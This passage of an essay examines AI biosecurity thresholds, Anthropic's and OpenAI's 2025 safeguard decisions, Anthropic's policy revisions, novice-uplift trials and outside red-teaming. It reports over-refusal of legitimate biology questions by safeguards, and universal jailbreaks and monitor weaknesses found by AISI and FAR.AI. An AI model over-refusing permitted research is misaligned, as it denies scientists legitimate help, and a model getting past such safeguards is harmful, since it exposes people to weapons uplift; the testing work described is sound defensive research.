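This suggests that the date depended more on when the safeguards were ready than on what the agent could do. It doesn't prove that o3 had crossed the threshold, because the agent may have been below it too.

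Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI safety as thezvi, raised a separate objection in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*. He was uneasy that OpenAI had published its new framework just before releasing a model assessed under it, which left open the possibility that the company had changed the old rules because they stood in the way. He believed this had not happened, but noted that he would have no way of knowing if it had. He also thought OpenAI had allowed too little time for testing.

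### Whether Anthropic acted ahead of need

The same charge applies to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also beat the expert average on the VCT. Anthropic released it under ASL-2 in February 2025 after judging it "sufficiently far below" CBRN-3. The company expected later models to come near the threshold soon, and it released Claude Opus 4 three months later.

Anthropic's case for leaving the earlier model under ASL-2 was better than OpenAI's case for o3, because Anthropic had measured uplift directly. Its planning trial found an uplift of 1.53× on the later rubric, well under its 2.8× threshold. Despite its limits, the trial measured what the threshold is about, which a virology exam does not.

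Anthropic had started work on its new safeguards well before those three months, which would have been very little time to build and test them. In October 2024, it published a plan for ASL-3 with four layers: access controls, live classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and a process for detecting and patching jailbreaks. All four were in the system it switched on in May 2025. Its main paper on the classifiers appeared in January 2025, and it wrote publicly about requiring a second person's approval for access to model weights as early as July 2023.

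Anthropic's claim to have acted ahead of need therefore holds up fairly well, but only in the sense that it acted before it had evidence of need. It had no margin, because the ASL-3 safeguards arrived with the first model for which the company could not rule out needing them, and some parts, such as the limits on outgoing data, were still preliminary. Because the timing was so tight, it matters whether Anthropic met its original standard or one it had recently relaxed.

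### The promise to define ASL-4

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, compared the company's approach to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed Anthropic to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", including both the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would give warning of them. The aim was for the company to always know what the next level required before it got close.

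Anthropic withdrew the commitment on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before launching Opus 4. In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it would add needless complexity because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

That reason is sensible, because a model might become dangerous in biology long before it did in automated research, and a single scale of levels handles that badly. But Anthropic did little to draw attention to the change. On its public page of policy updates, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. To find the old promise, readers had to open the policy's changelog or a marked-up comparison of the two versions.

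Anthropic kept part of the original promise. By May 2025 it had defined the next biological threshold and tested Opus 4 against it, but it had not worked out the safeguards that a model above that threshold would need. In 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined".

Anthropic never determined that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but that is a weak, technical defense because the company was already operating under ASL-3. The point of defining ASL-4 early was to settle its requirements while meeting them still required no sacrifice, and Anthropic lost that advantage.

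### The change to insider security

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that the ASL-3 Security Standard had to protect against. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

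A footnote to the standard, which Anthropic reprinted in its May report, defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. The term includes anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. Among employees, the standard covers only "basic" insiders, who have neither kind of access, so it leaves out those who could steal the weights most easily.

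Anthropic gave two reasons that bear on biological weapons:

- The danger it had in mind depends on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than a theft.
- Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the overall risk.

The second reason is plausible for the attackers CBRN-3 covers. A lone novice is unlikely to have a friend with access to Anthropic's most sensitive systems, and a government that can plant or bribe an employee may already have weapons experts.

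The first argument is weaker. Anyone who steals the weights can post them online, which would give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak within days but can't recall stolen weights. In the same month, in its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that theft would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that its biological threat model depends on, which seems to conflict with the idea that theft hardly matters.

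Anthropic kept its controls on these employees, such as requiring a colleague's approval, but it no longer had to show that those controls would stop the people best placed to get around them. It called this a "minor revision". The timing suggests that Anthropic might not have met the old requirement by launch day, but nothing it has published confirms or rules this out.

### What version 3 did to fixed commitments

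Anthropic opened version 2.2 of its policy by describing it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It opened version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, by calling the policy "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", and it revised the rest of the document to match.

Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it will take whatever its competitors do, and another of recommendations for the whole industry, which it hopes to follow but says it cannot promise to follow alone.

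| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help for novices making known weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever competitors do |
| Help for stronger groups making new weapons | ASL-4, not yet spelled out | Protections as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; tougher security is a recommendation |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training, use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
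| Regular publication | Reports tied to particular models | A Risk Report on all public models every three to six months |

Little changed for the risk that led to the 2025 decisions. Anthropic promised to keep safeguards at least as robust as its first classifiers, along with the bug bounty, access controls and security measures. These commitments go further than its recommendation to the industry for this threshold, which mentions only "opportunistic" theft of model weights.

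The bigger change is to what Anthropic will do if a future model needs stronger safeguards. Under version 3.0, the company commits to delaying a model if it has a clear lead over competitors, or if all its leading competitors can show that they have the risks under control and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Both conditions apply only to "highly capable" models, a label Anthropic currently assigns based on how much a model could speed up AI research. A model could therefore cross either biological threshold without triggering a commitment to delay.

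Anthropic attributed the rewrite partly to its experience with biology. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. Slower studies did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

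In May 2025, the same uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to act under its own policy. But it was weak evidence for persuading anyone else, which is the failure Anthropic described in 2026.

Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that no company could provide some of the strictest protections alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which had written that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

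Anthropic also argued that a careful company that pauses alone may let careless ones take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic gave up the commitment in anticipation of a situation that it conceded in the policy itself "has not yet arisen".

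The first model Anthropic assessed under version 3 was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that section of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic put less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk. The model scored 57.4% on the VCT, about 2.6 times the expert average. It scored 81% and 94% on the two long virology tasks, both above Anthropic's old rule-in threshold of 80%. Anthropic concluded that, with its safeguards in place, the catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible".

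### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company always reserved the right to revise its policy. It had also written an escape clause, which it later broadened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

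But Anthropic had also encouraged people to take the commitment seriously. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once dismissed a skeptic by writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Both accounts appear in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique that Mowshowitz published on thezvi in April 2026. He concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, including in deciding whether to support the company.

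Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that he never claimed they couldn't move. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded more in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

There is little disagreement about whether Anthropic should have kept its old policy; the dispute is over how far anyone should trust its next promises. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held to account for the broken promise. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change before it had to break a commitment in practice.

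Williams and Freund were critical at first and then became more favorable. They had never thought a pause likely, and they thought the old rules gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could be very costly. The two precautionary decisions of 2025 partly fit that worry. Anthropic and OpenAI both made their declarations as soon as their safeguards were ready, when declaring no longer meant holding back a product. Companies that had simply prepared well would be expected to do the same, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

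They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic had to get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a highly capable model and was heavily redacted.

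Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since, according to the changelog of version 3.4. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which partly addressed the complaint that Anthropic was grading itself.

In May, it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. The first change raises the threshold and the second lowers it, so the net effect is unclear.

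In July, Anthropic also stopped promising to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It must now share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

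## The case that no dangerous capability was shown, and what trials with novices found

The timing of the safeguards matters only if the models were dangerous without them, and in mid-2025 nobody had shown that they were. Anthropic and OpenAI conceded this when they called their decisions precautionary. Skeptics also doubt that the companies' tests could have shown such a danger. A novice with excellent written advice still has to get into a laboratory, do the work by hand and persist through months of failed experiments, which written exams don't measure.

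At the time, the dispute was mostly about what the tests left out. In February 2026, two research teams published trials of novices who had used models from mid-2025. The models gave no clear benefit to novices working in a laboratory but a large benefit to those answering questions at a computer.

### What written tests leave out

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI three weeks after Claude Opus 4 came out, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common public sets were the VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP, and models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP.

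Ho and Berg doubted that some of these questions measured anything an attacker would need. ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench that OpenAI adapted, consists of published procedures with errors added, but an attacker could look up the correct version. They thought WMDP was closer to a science quiz. They gave more weight to the VCT because it focuses on practical laboratory knowledge about viruses, but were still reluctant to conclude from multiple-choice scores that a model would give a novice useful help.

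They also discussed two objections that no written test can answer. The first is that some tacit knowledge is "somatic", meaning that people learn it with their hands. The second is that the work needs a well-equipped laboratory, which virologists have described as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". In a planning trial, participants at most write about the laboratory.

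Ho and Berg accepted neither objection in full. In their reading, virologists treat manual skill as one of several bottlenecks, and some tacit knowledge is not manual. Many people also have access to a suitable laboratory. So a model could still make some people dangerous, though fewer than if the objections had no merit.

The published results could not settle whether the models had dangerous capabilities, because the companies kept most of their harder tests private. Outsiders could not tell, for instance, how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although Ho and Berg considered it broadly as capable as Opus 4. They granted that some secrecy keeps dangerous detail from attackers, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the range of possible scores, which is harmless.

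### A threshold that no score could reach

That range matters because Anthropic's planning trial measured uplift as a ratio of average scores, and a ratio of 5 marked a significant additional risk. The group without Claude averaged 25%, so the group with Claude would have needed to average 125% to reach that ratio, which is impossible if a perfect plan scores 100%. Ho and Berg wondered whether scores could exceed 100%, and the system card does not make this clear.

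If scores cannot exceed 100%, the largest possible ratio was 4. That maximum falls as the control group's score rises, so a perfect assistant looks safer when people do better without it. If the novices with only the internet had averaged 40%, perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have given a ratio of 2.5, which Anthropic's scheme counts as acceptable.

Odds have no such ceiling. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and a 63% chance (the Opus 4 group's average score) is odds of about 1.7 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 5.1. This is only an illustration, because average rubric scores aren't chances. But the same result can look like a 2.5-fold or a fivefold improvement depending on the measure. Several of the later trials report odds ratios, which readers easily mistake for the ratio of the two chances.

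Despite these complaints, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They found no strong evidence either way on whether models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but the high scores made the danger plausible. Anthropic's policy put the burden on showing safety, so this uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards. Skeptics are therefore right that the danger was unproven, but that doesn't make the decision wrong. To show that the safeguards were unnecessary, they would need evidence that real novices with these models don't get much further than novices without them.

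### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site looked for such evidence in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

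The trial used the models at issue in the 2025 decisions or close relatives of them. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 models from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they were released. The classifier guards were off, so the trial measured what the models could do for a novice rather than what the safeguards would let through.

Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff told them the goals and trained them in safety, but gave them no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling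 DNA and producing the virus.

Only nine people succeeded, four with models (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is so wide that, with 6.6% of the internet group finishing, the model group's true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.1, and the result does not rule out a ratio of that size. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

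The partial results lean toward a small benefit:

- In growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group got through. The steps aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so this is less impressive than it sounds.
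- Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The cell result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test for benefit. It was significant (P = 0.025) when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. This suggests a benefit, but the cell result was one of several outcomes.

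Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access grew more confident that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. It made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. But it also limited participants to 39 four-hour sessions, about four weeks of full-time work, and forbade them to study at home. Anthropic's definition of CBRN-3 allows an attacker up to a year, so someone who was making slow progress when the trial ended after eight weeks might have succeeded with more time.

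The AI companies helped pay for the study through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which also had a seat on the study's advisory board. The companies had some interest in a reassuring result, but the researchers registered the main outcome measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

### How the result changed expert opinion

Most specialists had expected the models to help more. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

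The virologists made the worst forecasts, 30% and 40%. They overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, apparently because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to begin. The sample is small, but the result should lower confidence in tests where experts judge how much a model would help someone else, such as OpenAI's survey of seven specialists about ChatGPT agent.

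Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A large outbreak meant one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, whether it came from an attack or a laboratory accident. So the forecasters changed their estimates only slightly after seeing the skeptics' best evidence, and most governments would still want to reduce the remaining risk.

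### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The transcripts point to a more complicated explanation for the result than the one skeptics had predicted, which was that the models gave good advice and the novices couldn't carry it out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice made at a computer, before any laboratory work.

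In the original analysis, 60 participants in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that about four in five had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. The reanalysis team read the participants' notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, whose attempts could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

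Bad planning stopped 31 of the 60 people, and a lack of hands-on skill stopped 17 of the 29 who had a workable plan. The models often gave wrong advice on planning, the part of the task where one would expect software to help most. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those 29, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may have been more able to begin with.

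Better models would change little if the novices' only problem was poor manual skill, but they could make the barrier much lower if the models' own errors were a large part of it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

Some biologists think bench work was never much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people lump together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques within weeks without supervision, and a whole procedure within weeks or months, but that learning to diagnose undocumented problems takes years. They add that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

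The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to depend on skills usually passed on by a mentor. But more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to complete all three core tasks, and most of the graduates in that statistic had teachers. The argument also depends on the claim by Jia and colleagues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which outsiders, for good reason, can't easily check.

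### Novices at a computer

SecureBio and the company Scale AI tested whether models bring novices up to expert level on biology tasks that don't require lab work. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and working without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or without.

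Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They could use several models at once, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the normal safeguards on. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The effect is large by either measure, and the whole interval is well above 1.

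| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not compared here | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not compared here |

On the first two tests, people with no biology training who used models beat specialists who had only the internet, but they often did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice the score of novices using models, so the novices were missing correct answers that a model could give on its own.

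The exception was the long-form virology task, where models gave no benefit. Everyone in it received the key scientific paper at the start, so no one had to search for it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result. If they are right, much of a model's benefit to a novice comes from finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this one task is weak evidence.

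Zhang and colleagues also drew a strong conclusion about safeguards, writing in their abstract that participants "reported little difficulty" in getting past them. They based this on the 89.6% of participants with models who gave no sign of difficulty, but not mentioning difficulty isn't quite the same as reporting little of it. The figure is also weak evidence about ASL-3, because most participants never used Opus 4 and Anthropic did not intend its safeguards to block everything in tests like the VCT.

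### What government testers found

In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a similar gain in written work. People without expertise who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The size of the gain in percentage points depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 5% of that group had written a feasible protocol, the odds ratio would imply about 20% with a model. If 20% had, it would imply about 54%.

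AISI counted a protocol as feasible if it scored at least 5 out of 10 on its rubric, meaning that it included everything essential. It then had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the rubric was sound. This makes its result more informative than a quiz score, though a novice would still have to carry out the protocol.

AISI also reported from its own laboratory studies that novices can succeed at hard tasks when they have a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Success with a model doesn't show uplift unless people without one succeed less often. Heavier users may have succeeded more often because determined people both ask more questions and do better work. In the Active Site trial, how much people used the models did not predict their success at growing cells.

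Earlier studies were smaller or used weaker models. A 2023 RAND experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a model and those written with only the internet. Anthropic cited it as a contrast to its own trial and argued that models had since become much better. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine task with bacteria. The pilot also found no significant difference, but with so few participants it could have detected only a very large one.

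### Why the trials point different ways

| Study | What counted as success | Effect of access to models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active Site, laboratory | Completing three core tasks in eight weeks | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, computer | Answering correctly | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| AISI, protocol writing | Writing a feasible protocol | Odds ratio 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |

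The choice of measure isn't the reason. Success was rare enough in the laboratory that the odds ratio, which would be about 0.78, is close to the plain ratio.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two February trials, suggests that models may help much more with digital work than with physical work. That is probably true, but it leaves out differences in how the two groups used the models. In the computer study, experts wrote the questions and included the relevant facts, and some participants had tested language models before. In the laboratory, a novice had to notice that something had gone wrong, decide what mattered and describe it to the model. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their experiment.

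Mistakes also have worse consequences in a laboratory than on a quiz, where they only lose points. When participants with models in the computer study said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a confident wrong answer can waste a week, and this can happen in each of the three consecutive core tasks.

The trials conflict even on computer work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with models scored 77.8% on one DNA design task, compared with 16.7% for those without. In the laboratory trial, models often led people to the wrong DNA for their assembly task. Participants in the Zhang study could program, while those in the laboratory trial mostly used a chat window, which suggests that the user's skill mattered at least as much as the model.

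The laboratory trial deserves more weight than the computer studies on the question behind the thresholds, because it comes closer to what an attacker would have to do. Its results suggest that the models of mid-2025 were unlikely to enable an ordinary beginner to complete this kind of work within two months. But the trial doesn't rule out meaningful help. The wording of CBRN-3 and High covers assistance, which could include a better plan or a shorter search, and the computer studies show that novices got plenty of such help.

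It also provides little evidence about people slightly above beginner level. The review suggests that users with some university biology may benefit more, because they ask better questions and catch more errors. OpenAI's experts also expected such users to benefit more. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the benefit for growing cells, but nobody in the trial had much experience.

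### What the results can't say about later models

The trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the results appeared six months later. Luca Righetti, a senior author, wrote in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that four new leading models came out during the trial. Setting it up had taken four people more than a year. He proposed running such trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies can do before each release. The study cost $1.9 million, less than the figure he gives for developing LAB-Bench.

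Forecasters predicted that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. They had overestimated the models in the original trial and may have overcorrected. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, which appeared later, suggests faster improvement, at least in planning.

Other evidence from late 2026 is less clear. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design a complete DNA assembly experiment. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable protocol in 27.0% of cases and failed 14 of the 50 tasks even with ten attempts. It usually failed because it skipped checks that an experienced biologist would make routinely, rather than because it lacked knowledge, and a novice is least likely to notice that those checks are missing. So the newest models no longer make some of the errors from the Active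 Site trial, but they still can't be relied on to plan this sort of work from start to finish.

Most new trials with people have tested written plans rather than laboratory work. The AI developer Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, by having a small number of novices plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), graders looked for 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. The study was not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. Because it compared two models, it can show whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but not how much either model helps novices beyond what they could find on the internet. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

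Machines may also take over some of the handwork. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. Its users need less practical skill than they would at an ordinary bench. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed it when it broke, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with the laboratory. If such laboratories became common, though, the skeptics' best argument would apply to fewer attackers.

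### What caution costs biologists

If the models of mid-2025 gave novices only modest help, the safeguards prevented little harm at first but still hindered legitimate researchers. Most questions about growing viruses or altering DNA come from people doing ordinary science, and some of their questions closely resemble those an attacker would ask.

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate in biology. Anthropic's researchers found that a practical version of its classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. If, for illustration, biology made up 1% of those conversations and received all the extra refusals, an extra 38% of biology conversations would be refused. The real share is surely lower, but Anthropic's safeguards wrongly flagged about a fifth of one set of difficult biology questions.

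Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that safeguards "often restrict benevolent use" when scientists ask AI agents to run software for biological design. The interviews don't measure how much research these refusals have delayed. Exemptions for vetted customers should help large institutions most, because students and independent researchers will probably find it harder to prove that they are legitimate.

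In a piece published by METR, Righetti defends companies' decision to introduce safeguards before a trial like his had been run. He argues that safeguards take months to build, and that using them early generates complaints that help developers reduce false alarms. This is a good argument for building safeguards and trying them out, but a weaker one for keeping every restriction regardless of what trials find. Neither company has published what laboratory result would persuade it to loosen its restrictions.

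Developers' caution may also hinder legitimate research in ways that don't show up as refusals. Experts told NTI that developers had become less eager to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. Those connections could help a novice with the computer work that many participants in the Active Site trial failed, but they could also help a graduate student do similar work for a vaccine.

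## How the safeguards fared under outside testing and review

Safeguards that hinder biologists are worth having only if they also stop a determined attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI both let outsiders try to break their safeguards before launch and published some of the results. The testers repeatedly found ways through, which the companies then fixed. Over the following year, the best-protected systems became much harder to break, although the public evidence for this is patchy and much of it comes from the companies.

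### ChatGPT agent before launch

OpenAI recruited 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety, all of whom had tested its safeguards before. It gave them the agent with an early version of its protections and asked them to get as much dangerous material out of it as they could, using a rubric to score what they got. They sent in 179 submissions, each containing one or more conversations. They considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent had refused harmless requests.

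Sixteen of the 179 submissions (9%) scored above OpenAI's internal risk threshold. The testers' overall success rate is unknown, because they chose which conversations to submit and OpenAI did not publish how many attempts they made. OpenAI says it either patched each of the 16 or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. It did not say how many fell into each group, so the number of genuine failures could be 16 or far fewer.

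At least 94 submissions looked unsafe to a specialist but fell below OpenAI's threshold. That may be reasonable, since OpenAI is trying to prevent severe harm and a specialist might object to much less serious harm. But the threshold is secret, so readers can't judge whether OpenAI set it in the right place.

The nonprofit FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three weaknesses that let testers get past some layers of protection but not all. It also warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure. Even so, FAR.AI judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

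The British government's AISI found the most serious flaws. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it discovered seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and wrote in the system card that it *would* share the updated system with AISI for further testing, which suggests AISI had not finished checking the repaired version when the agent launched.

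AISI had help that a real attacker would lack, including OpenAI's internal policy text and the private reasoning of its monitors. An outsider would therefore probably have found fewer than seven in the same time. But an attacker needs only one and could spend longer than AISI did looking for it.

The collaboration continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. By September, AISI had sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Some led to product changes, better-trained classifiers or fixes to how OpenAI enforced its rules. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Toward the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags.

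AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the agent's general security after release. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session, and its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. They were unrelated to biology, but they show that a product can ship with a serious weakness even after months of testing.

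### What the novice quiz can show

The specialists tested whether skilled people could break the safeguards, while OpenAI ran a trial to test whether novices could get useful help despite them. The novices spent at least a day getting used to the agent, then took one quiz with it and one without. Each quiz lasted an hour and had 10 to 15 long-answer questions.

| Quiz subject | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference (95% interval) |
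| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A toxin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| A bacterium | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the margins of error OpenAI published for each average. Both intervals include zero, so neither quiz shows that the agent helped, but both also include gains of 10 points or more.

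OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations (a Cohen's *d* of 0.6), or about 14 points on the first quiz and 16 on the second. Statisticians often call a *d* of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

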